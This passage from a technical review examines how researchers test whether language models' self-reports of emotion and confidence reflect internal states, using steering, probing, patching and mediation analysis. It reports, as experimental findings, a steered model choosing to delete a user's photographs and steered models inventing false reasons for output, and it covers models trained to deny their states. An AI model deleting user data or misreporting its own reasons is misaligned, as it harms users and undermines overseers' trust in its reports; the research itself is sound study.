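Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model labeled only 10 Red, all correctly. Zhou derived a fear direction from photographs screened to exclude damaged buildings and disasters, then added it at half the average difference between fearful and neutral photographs.

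| Steering | Red labels | Share of unsafe buildings labelled Red | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 27% | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 38 | 76% | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0% | 2.17 |
| Random direction of the same size | 14 | 32% | 0.90 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how much evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings labelled Red, F the share of other buildings labelled Red, and z the function that converts a share to the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

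d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means that the model needs more evidence before it calls a building unsafe. Adding fear lowered c by 1.5, while d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The steered model called buildings unsafe more readily but was no better at recognising damage, and it gave a Red label to 10 of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe.

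The exact values of d′ and c are less certain than they look because they depend on a correction. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that counts zero false alarms as half of one. This correction doesn't affect the rise from 10 to 38 Red labels.

Steering the model only while it wrote the description produced 94.4% of the gain in unsafe buildings found, and steering it only while it chose the label produced 5.6%. In the first case, the steering stopped before the model chose a label, so the fear direction must have worked through the written description and the cases and rules that the system retrieved based on it.

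Average total severity in the model's descriptions of the damage rose by 1.55 points when Zhou added fear and by 1.29 points when Zhou subtracted it, although the labels moved in opposite directions. The effect passed through the text, but the severity ratings could not have explained both results. A researcher might still have used them as a mediator, because they looked like the most relevant numbers in the text.

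Zhou also identified 256 neurons that responded to fearful photographs. Switching them off reduced the model's recognition of fear by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected its recognition of other emotions. In the building task, switching them off or amplifying them had no clear effect. So neurons can help a model recognise an emotion without mediating the effect of that emotion's direction on another decision.

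### What to call the direction

Zhou describes the effect as specific to threat, partly because a happiness direction of the same relative strength raised the detection rate for unsafe buildings by less than 3 percentage points. This rules out a general effect of emotion, but the effect could still come from unpleasantness in general. Sadness was the obvious comparison, but Zhou could not use it because the sadness direction made the model call almost every photograph sad at every positive strength tested. The "fear" direction may therefore represent something broader than fear.

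This problem affects all of these methods because the researcher chooses the label. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes gave very different results when researchers classified the board as black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". They also point out that a probe for truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two overlap in most datasets. They recommend testing whether a supposed mental state has the right effect on behaviour across many kinds of situation.

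In the fairness game, a direction derived from angry and calm texts might represent anger, conflict, or rule-breaking. It also may not concern the model. Martorell and Bianchi cite 2026 work by Sofroniew and colleagues in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in a text. A researcher could compare unfair splits with equally unpleasant events that are nobody's fault, such as a storm that destroys half the points. If the direction responds equally to both, the label "anger" is probably wrong.

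### What this adds to rated emotion

Steering can show whether a rating depends on internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi steered models along the direction for a state such as wellbeing, the rating of that state moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average shift between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the state. But without steering, the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's anger rating may therefore carry information about its internal state but be more closely related to a state other than anger. A state can also go unreported, since *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models steered towards pain rarely reported it, even when it was recognisable in their answers.

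The studies of games and buildings also show that emotion directions can change decisions. Neither result shows that such a state normally mediates a treatment's effect. For that, the treatment must also produce enough of the state, which steering does not measure. Suppose an unfair split raises the probability of punishment by 40 percentage points, and adding one unit of anger raises it by 20, where a unit is the average difference in activations between angry and calm texts. If the split moves the activations by 0.1 units along that direction, anger accounts for about 2 of the 40 points. If it moves them by 1.5 units, anger accounts for about 30.

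*Social Priors* (2026) examined whether directions associated with emotion could explain why training had changed how much some models trusted and cooperated with others. The trained models' behaviour was associated with these directions, and strong steering along them affected it, but the paper concludes that these results don't explain the effect of the training. It also reports that a nominal push of one unit moved the measured activations by about 1.9 times the natural difference that defined the unit, because the push accumulated across layers.

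A researcher could test the claim in *Outraged AI* directly by combining these methods to run the missing condition, Y(1, H(0)). They would show an open model an unfair split, set its activations along the anger direction to the value they had after a fair split, and let it choose without asking how it felt. If the model punished less, and patching random directions or directions for other unpleasant states made little difference, that would be good evidence that something like anger mediated part of the effect of unfairness on punishment. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Zhou ran this condition, and researchers can't run it on models such as o3-mini, whose activations are not public.

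The table compares these methods with mediation analysis on verbal reports and with replacing the report's text.

| Method | What the researcher manipulates | Main assumption | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation on verbal reports | Only the treatment | Reports are as good as random, given the treatment and controls | The treatment changes the report, and the report predicts the decision |
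| Replacing the report | The written report | Inserted text acts like text the model wrote itself | The words of the report change the decision |
| Probing | Nothing inside the model | The probe reads the named concept and not something that accompanies it | The activations contain information about the concept |
| Activation patching | Activations, set to their values in another run | The patch uses the model's normal pathways | These activations carry part of the treatment's effect |
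| Steering | Activations, pushed along a direction | The push resembles a natural change in one state | Changing the activations in this way changes the decision |

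## Changing an internal state and asking the model about it

If a rating of anger measures anger, then making a model angrier should raise the rating, even when the prompt stays the same. Steering lets researchers test this in any model whose activations they can edit. It is harder to show that the report changed because the state changed than to show that both changed.

### Concept injection

Lindsey ran the best-known test of this kind on Claude models from 2025 and earlier. To build a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. In a new prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the vector at one layer while the model read and answered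 the question, and on control trials he added nothing.

When researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model immediately replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

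Across 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so false alarms can't account for the 20% success rate.

Explaining the set-up to the model also helped it notice the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Asking how an unfair split feels is closer to this question than to the version with the explanation.

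Another of Lindsey's experiments asked the model about what led to an output, which is closer to the kind of report a mediation study needs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that reply, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, but it was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word and that state had not caused it.

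### Causal bypassing

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett compare two causal diagrams. In the one researchers hope for, the intervention changes the state, and the state causes the report. In the other, the intervention causes the state and the report separately, and the state has no effect on the report. The model reports its new state correctly in both cases. Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires a causal process linking the state to the report, so only the first case would meet it.

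Morris and Plunkett give three examples:

- Training a model to take risks may also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". It would go on saying so even if its taste for risk somehow disappeared.
- A hint in a prompt may influence a model's reasoning and also lead the model to mention the hint, without the influence causing the mention.
- A bread vector may make a model say that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes it talk about bread.

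The first example is a problem for the experiments with trained preferences, including some that Plunkett and Morris ran. As in the three-mechanism example, the report and the decision have a common cause, but here it is the experimenter's intervention instead of a hidden state. Assigning the intervention at random therefore doesn't help.

Morris and Plunkett recommend interventions that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state being reported. They argue that noticing an injection meets this standard but naming the injected concept does not. A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that names bread may only be writing the most likely word. But bread has nothing to do with having been injected, so it is hard to see why the vector would directly make the model say yes when asked whether it detects an injection. Lindsey also considered detection the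 more interesting result, but because it requires the model to work out whether its activations fit the context, not just put them into words.

A commenter on the post disagreed, with an analogy. Suppose you are writing a play in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, and somebody bets you $1,000 that you can't work in the word "aardvark". You have the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, though you have no view on what the patient really feels. A steered model may be in the same position. If the vector makes it inclined to mention bread, saying yes when asked about an injected thought is a natural way to do so. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a note to the post.

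Lindsey responded with a prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could now mention bread after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. One of their prompts rewarded the model for detecting an injection but penalised it for mentioning any concept. Detection continued at moderate rates, with no false alarms. The playwright explanation doesn't predict this, at least in its simple form.

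### A shift towards yes

Injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy*, an August 2026 post, objects that counting answers can miss a shift toward yes. Suppose that injection adds 4 to the log-odds of yes. If the log-odds start at −2, the probability of yes rises from 12% to 88%. If they start at −10, as they might for "Is the Earth flat?", it rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

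The post compared the log-odds directly in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question towards yes almost exactly as much as answers to the unrelated questions, with a difference of 0.013. Across models, this difference ranged from −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to +4.14 for one with 1.7 billion. Injection also tended to make confident answers less certain, whether they were yes or no. In another test, the experimenter asked about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model showed a significant difference between the two.

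In the comments, a researcher from a related study replied that the steering had stayed on while the models answered, so it could affect the answer directly. That researcher's own group steers only an earlier part of the conversation, before the model answers. They still find that models can sometimes identify the concept, which a general shift towards answering yes wouldn't explain.

Questions without a yes-or-no answer avoid much of the problem. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that a general shift towards yes accounted for all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the same model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger with 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers. A tendency to say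 yes wouldn't help the model choose among ten sentences, so it must have been using some effect of the injection.

### How a model comes to say yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, using vectors for 500 concepts. Just after the layer where they injected a vector, a very large number of components responded more strongly as the injection grew. They call these components evidence carriers, and each responds to different kinds of change. The carriers suppress a second set of components in later layers, called gates, which otherwise push the model towards answering no.

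They tested the gates by patching. Replacing the gates' values in injected runs with those from a run without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model falsely claim to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. These are the two crossed conditions of a mediation analysis. The model had no false alarms in unpatched ordinary runs, so the gates carry (39.5 − 10.1)/39.5 = 74% of the injection's effect on the answer by the first test and 25.1/39.5 = 64% by the second.

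Naming the concept relied on mostly different components. When the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar separation in behaviour. Models could notice an injection and then make up its content, and their most common wrong guess was "apple".

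Training affects whether a model reports what it detects. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chat training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a weaker injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low rate of reporting may therefore reflect what a model was trained to deny more than its access to its own activations.

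Critics have suggested that models in these experiments detect only that their activations are unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal change is introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into an answer. This definition seems reasonable, but a mediation model needs reports of which state the model is in and how strong it is. If reading about an unfair split makes a model angry, the model may not detect anything unusual, and the experimenter needs to know how angry it is. The best evidence for grounding is therefore about reports that something is unusual, which are of little use as mediators. Reports of content and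 degree would be useful, but they are also the most open to causal bypassing.

### Numeric ratings under steering

Martorell and Bianchi, who found that models' ratings rose and fell with steering, tested reports of how strong a state is. They followed eight models through 100 conversations of ten turns each, and asked for each rating in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later turns. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' ratings of the same states rose. If the ratings followed the probed states, the two should have moved together.

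The self-ratings weren't specific to the model either, and much of what they captured may have been the mood of the conversation. Across the four states, a model's rating of itself had a standardised association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of how "the assistant" seemed, and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of how the user seemed.

Steering is the strongest evidence that these ratings depend on internal states, because the ratings changed while the conversation stayed the same. But steering towards happiness might raise any rating of something pleasant, including the user's happiness. In two small models, Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe directions with 20 random directions, and steering along the probe had a larger effect than every random direction in only 4 of 8 cases. Having the steered model rate somebody else's state would be another useful control.

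### Injected pain that models don't report

Emilio Ferrara ran a control of this kind in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara steered models along this direction, or along directions for sadness or fear, during neutral tasks. He then asked each model, in a new turn, whether anything had changed and had it choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

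Steering changes what a model writes, so the model could guess its state by reading its own answer. Ferrara therefore collected each report twice, once with the steering present in the activations for the task and the answer, and once with the same text but no steering.

The main runs had 108 conditions, combining three model configurations, three emotions, four strengths and three wordings of the question, with 120 trials per condition. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the model named the emotion correctly with the state present but failed to name it from the text alone. The other two had one such trial each. Zero in 120 trials puts the true rate below about 2.5%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials.

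Information about the state was available just before the report began, when a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% from the text alone. After Ferrara trained small add-ons to report the state, most of the models named it correctly on every new task. The state also affected decisions. Qwen2.5-32B chose a button that deleted the user's photographs over one that turned on a desk lamp in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16–29% under the sadness direction.

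In its standard form, Qwen2.5-32B reported no change all 17,640 times it was asked. If a researcher used such reports as the mediator between steering and deletion, the path from steering to the reports (a) would be zero. The analysis would then count the whole effect as direct and miss the internal state, even though that state had a large effect.

Ferrara also kept the steering on while the models answered. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of their reports. At a higher strength, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else. The steering was affecting its judgements of emotion in general, so the reports were not evidence that it had detected its own state.

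The "pain" direction may be mislabeled. When Ferrara steered Llama and had it complete sentences beginning "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and none of the 160 completions in that check contained a word for physical pain. If the direction represents something more like self-reproach, a model would be right not to choose "pain". It would still be wrong to answer that nothing had changed, as the unmodified models usually did.

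### Size, wording or the state itself

Steering changed most of the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study but almost none of the reports in Ferrara's. Model size can't be the main reason for this difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Martorell and Bianchi also found that ratings from 27-billion-parameter models were no more specific to the right state than those from much smaller models, and Ferrara's 32-billion-parameter model gave the most uniform denials. Neither study tested models as large as Opus 4.1.

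The exact wording probably isn't the reason either. Ferrara's three wordings included a plain question about how the model felt, and five other wordings gave no better results for pain. The format of the answer matters more. Martorell and Bianchi averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the digit it wrote. A small change in probabilities therefore shifts the rating even if the most likely digit stays the same. A model that must choose a category can give the same answer despite such a change. When Ferrara examined probabilities, the Qwen models showed small shifts towards the correct label for joy, calm, the ocean and music, but not for pain or sadness.

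This last result suggests that the state matters too, plausibly because chat training affects claims about some states differently from others. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave questionnaires to 206 open models and compared 67 of them before and after chat training. The training raised claims of warmth, absorption and meaning in 62 of the 67. It had little average effect on claims of distress, but among trained models, larger ones claimed less distress (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while size made almost no difference before training (+0.11). In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim distress scored 0.19 on those items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a simulated person.

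So chat training could make a model deny pain while admitting to calm. But Ferrara also tested a Qwen model with an add-on that removes the trained denial of feelings, and that model didn't name pain either. When the question mentioned injected patterns, it chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90–96% of trials, including those without steering.

The two studies' results most likely differ because they measured different things. Martorell and Bianchi's wellbeing direction runs from sad to happy, so it should overlap with the sadness that Ferrara's models failed to report. A state can move a rating by a point or two without the model identifying that state in its report, and some of that movement may be the kind of general effect on answers that Ferrara's control removed. Collecting both kinds of report while steering the same model along the same direction, with the same controls,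 would settle much of the question.

### Why accurate reports are not enough

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) argues that no pattern of reports, however accurate, can show that a model reads its own states. Suppose a model consults its anger and, after a certain prompt, writes 7 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.7. A second mechanism could ignore the anger and draw a random number between 0 and 1, writing 7 if the number is below 0.3 and 8 otherwise. If it did the same for every other prompt, using that prompt's probabilities, it would always produce the same reports as the first mechanism, with the same probabilities. The two would differ only if somebody changed the anger without changing the prompt.

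The argument is correct but proves little, since one could imagine a lookup table in place of almost any mechanism, and the paper uses it only to set up an experiment. It applies more strongly to language models than to people, though. The prompt fixes a model's activations before the model writes anything, so anything we could predict about the report from an internal state, we could in principle also predict from the prompt. More transcripts of ordinary runs therefore won't show whether the report depends on that state or on the prompt by some other route.

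The researchers tested whether a model's reports depend on the state named in the question or on the surrounding text. For each of three open models, they collected answers under steering towards joy, anger, fear and calm. They then turned the steering off and asked the model what it would answer if steered towards one emotion, say joy. Some prompts included four misleading demonstrations, answers given under a different emotion, say anger. The score was the word overlap between the model's report and its real answer under anger, minus the overlap with its real answer under joy. A positive score means the report was closer to the answer for the wrong emotion.

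| Model | No demonstrations | Misleading demonstrations | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.025 | +0.030 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.022 | +0.044 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 | +0.114 | 0.126 |

All three models' reports moved towards the wrong emotion. The shifts are modest on a scale where the real answers for the correct emotion score between −0.75 and −0.96. The first column is arguably more striking, because it shows that even without misleading examples, the reports were hardly closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones, so there was little accuracy for the examples to reduce.

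The conclusion is also limited because the model wasn't steered when it gave the report, so it had no state of joy to report on and could only predict what it would say. A stricter test would steer the model during the report and also vary the demonstrations. The result is still a reason for caution about prompts that contain examples, such as the one in *Outraged AI*.

### What a report must pass

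Before using a model's anger rating in place of its anger in a mediation analysis, a researcher should check that the rating changes when the anger changes and the prompt stays fixed. The change should be larger than the model could produce by reading its own altered text, and larger than the change in its ratings of somebody else's anger. Steering the model towards fear or sadness should move its anger rating less than steering it towards anger does. If the anger is held fixed, new examples or a reworded question should make little difference to the rating. The rating also has to track the anger as it was before the question was asked.

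The treatment must also change the internal state by enough to explain a, its effect on the rating. Suppose that steering a model by one unit of anger raises its rating by 2 points, and that an unfair split raises the rating by 3 points but moves the activations by only 0.1 units. If the relationship is roughly linear, anger accounts for 0.2 of the 3 points. The other 2.8 points come by some other route, perhaps directly from the words of the prompt. A rating can therefore pass every test under strong steering even when the internal state explains little of a.

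Even if a rating passes, the researcher still has to correct b for measurement error, and sequential ignorability has to hold for the anger itself.

Anyone who can run these tests can already read and edit the model's activations, so they could patch the state directly without asking for a rating. Validated ratings would be most useful to researchers who can only exchange text with a model, and those researchers would have to rely on the model's developer to validate the ratings.

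## Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model's report of its confidence is easier to check than a report of anger or pain, because a researcher can compare it with whether the answer was right and with the probability the model gave that answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) combined stated confidence, probes, steering and mediation analysis to study why a model answers some questions and abstains from others.

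### Four phases

Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The prompts asked for only a number, without reasoning. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence by dividing the log-odds between options by a constant fitted on other questions. They call the corrected probability calibrated confidence. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 98% into 72% in a choice between two options. To measure verbal confidence, they showed each model the question and its own answer in a separate pass and asked how likely the answer was to be correct,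 on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1. It abstained more often when its calibrated confidence in Phase 1 had been lower, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

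In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma while it faced the five options. In Phase 4, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold that ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, though not exactly as instructed. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can follow such an instruction, but not that it usually would.

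### What the ratings predicted

Verbal confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating 53–60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For calibrated confidence, the range was 63–75%. Yet verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence, the question's difficulty and some measures of its content.

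The table shows how well regressions predicted abstention in Phase 2. The figures are pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 if the regression predicts no better than the average abstention rate would.

| Model | Controls only | With calibrated confidence | With verbal confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
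| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

No rating was in the context when a model decided whether to abstain, so the rating can't have caused the decision. But a question about an obscure prize, for example, might lead a model both to give a low rating and to abstain, without any state of confidence behind either. The controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. To control for each question's meaning, the researchers summarised it in ten numbers, which captured only 23% of the variation in their measure of meaning.

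Kumaran and colleagues infer that abstention depends partly on a self-assessment that the output probabilities do not capture. Noise could explain some of their evidence. If the rating and the probability were imperfect measures of a single state, the two together would predict abstention better than either alone. But the measure that was worse at predicting correctness should then also have been worse at predicting abstention. In Gemma, the rating was worse at predicting correctness but better at predicting abstention, which favours the researchers' view.

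The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its Phase 1 answer. At the best layer, the probes explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence. Adding one measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. They conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

The 58% is expected, because the model computes its output probabilities from these activations. The 39% is more interesting, but the model produced the rating in a later pass over a different prompt, so the probe did not read the activations that produced it. The probe may have detected properties of the question and its options that affected the rating when the model processed them again. The options must have mattered, because a probe placed before them predicted neither measure.

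The activations also predicted abstention in Phase 2. Even after the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence, there was a 77% chance that the activations ranked a question on which Gemma abstained above one that it answered. So the two measures leave out much of the information that predicts abstention.

### Steering towards and away from answering

To build a steering direction, the researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2. On half of them, the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other half it was only slightly more probable. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added or subtracted it at the last token of the prompt on 500 new questions.

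Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the steering and reversed when the direction was reversed. These results are strong evidence that the direction affects abstention. The researchers compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered in random directions. However, the steering vectors were at most 6% of the activations' average length, and a random vector that small would be unlikely to change so many decisions in such an orderly way.

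It is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The researchers selected the 50 questions by the gap between the best answer and abstaining, and the average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other. The direction could therefore represent confidence in an answer, a leaning towards the fifth option, or a mixture. Kumaran and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a steering direction should come from the context in which researchers apply it, so that it captures confidence as the model uses it to decide. This is common practice, but it also makes the direction more likely to include part of the decision.

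A model that loses confidence should first abstain on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, but Gemma showed only a weak tendency to do this. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the opposite push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If it answered the first set of questions the same way both times, its accuracy on the additional questions was about 51%. Gemma's calibrated confidence was never a very good guide to correctness, so a larger difference would have been surprising.

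### The 93% that was mediated

Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether steering changed the model's confidence or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They calculated both mediators from the output probabilities and the decisions, without using the verbal ratings.

Let m be the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. The first mediator is the change in m that steering produced on a question:

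M₁ = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

The second mediator, M₂, measures what they call a policy shift, a change in how willing the model is to answer at the same level of confidence. They fitted one curve relating the best option's probability to abstention in unsteered runs, and another in steered runs. M₂ is the difference between the two curves at the probability observed on each trial.

The effects below are changes in the log-odds of abstaining for each unit of steering strength.

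| Path | Effect | Relative to the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the change in confidence (M₁) | −0.55 | 67% |
| Through the policy shift (M₂) | −0.22 | 26% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |
| Sum of the three | −1.09 | 133% |
| Total effect, from a separate regression | −0.82 | 100% |

The paper reports that the two indirect paths account for 93.3% of the total effect. The direct effect, which the paper also reports, is 39% as large as the total, not the 7% a reader would naturally assume. The paper explains that the parts need not add up to the total in a logistic model.

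Suppose a model answers 10% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, with equal numbers of each, and steering multiplies the odds of answering by 9 on every question. The model then answers 50% of the hard questions and 98.8% of the easy ones. Its overall answer rate rises from 50% to 74.4%, so the overall odds rise only from 1 to 2.9. Nothing confounds this comparison, since steering has the same strength on both kinds of question. Still, the estimated effect of steering on the log-odds is 2.2 in a regression that includes difficulty and 1.1 in one that leaves it out.

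Statisticians call this the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* notes that adjusting for a variable that predicts the outcome moves the odds ratio further from 1, even if the treatment doesn't affect that variable. For Gemma, the direct-effect regression includes the two mediators and the total-effect regression doesn't, so the parts are on a larger scale than the total. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports advice to use the product of coefficients with a yes-or-no outcome only if it occurs in less than 10% of cases. Gemma abstained far more often than that in most steering conditions.

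The percentage therefore depends on the formula. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* lists three ways to calculate the proportion mediated, which would agree in a linear regression. With a combined indirect effect of −0.77, they give:

indirect / total = 0.77 / 0.82 = 94%

indirect / (indirect + direct) = 0.77 / 1.09 = 71%

1 − direct / total = 1 − 0.32 / 0.82 = 61%

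The first matches the paper's 93.3%, apart from rounding. Kumaran and colleagues say that the relative contributions remain interpretable despite the non-additivity. If so, 71% is the better figure, because it compares effects from the same regression.

### A mediator that contains the decision

A more basic problem is that M₁ includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always answered with the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every real option, that is, whenever m was negative. Calibration doesn't change this, because it keeps the options in the same order. The analysis therefore treats m as a cause of the decision to abstain, even though the sign of m is that decision.

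Suppose that without steering, the best option on one question has a probability of 0.40 and abstaining has 0.25, so m is 0.15. If steering lowers m by 0.20, to −0.05, the model abstains. On another question, m starts at 0.30, so the same change leaves it at 0.10 and the model answers. Apart from ties, the starting value of m and M₁ together determine the decision, so there can be no direct effect. The estimate of −0.32 probably arises because the regression leaves out the starting value and assumes a simple shape for the relationship.

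M₂ has a similar problem, because the researchers fitted its curves to the abstention decisions that it is supposed to explain.

The paper's own analysis of Phase 4 supports this objection. It found that the best option's probability already reflected the threshold instruction when measured with abstention available. The paper called this measure post-decisional and used Phase 1 confidence instead. But the mediators for Phase 3 also come from runs in which abstention was available.

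Steering also does not randomise the mediators. The researchers assigned the pushes, so the effects of steering on M₁ and on abstention are causal. The coefficient b₁, however, comes from comparing trials that had the same push but different changes in m. Reading it as an effect requires sequential ignorability. The starting value of m is an obvious reason to doubt that assumption, because when the options are closely matched, a push tends to move probabilities most, and the decision also changes most easily.

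Kumaran and colleagues measured every change against the same question without steering, which removes stable differences between questions from the mediator. When they also controlled for difficulty, the share of the effect passing through M₁ rose slightly, to 71.0%, or 70.5% with a difficulty score based on Gemma's own accuracy. They take the weak correlation between the two mediators (−0.24) as support for treating them as separate paths. The main assumption they state is that there is no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention.

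The experiment already guarantees that assumption. The doubtful assumption is the one about confounding between the mediators and abstention, because difficulty is only a rough substitute for the starting value of m. A better mediator would be the best option's share of the probability given to the four real options, excluding abstention. Kumaran and colleagues calculated probabilities this way for another analysis. This mediator would still not be randomly assigned, but it would at least be a different quantity from the outcome.

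The evidence that some internal state controls abstention comes from the steering. The mediation analysis describes how the output probabilities changed along with the decisions, but we can't tell from its percentages how much of the effect was due to confidence. The evidence about verbal confidence is only predictive, since nobody asked the steered model how confident it was.

### Confidence or readiness to commit

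A follow-up study brought steering closer to the ratings. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models, including four reasoning models, to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate call, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or abstain.

Kumaran scored the ratings by how well they ranked pairs of cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 46 comparisons, the ratings scored on average 0.16 higher at predicting the decision than at predicting correctness. For calibrated confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

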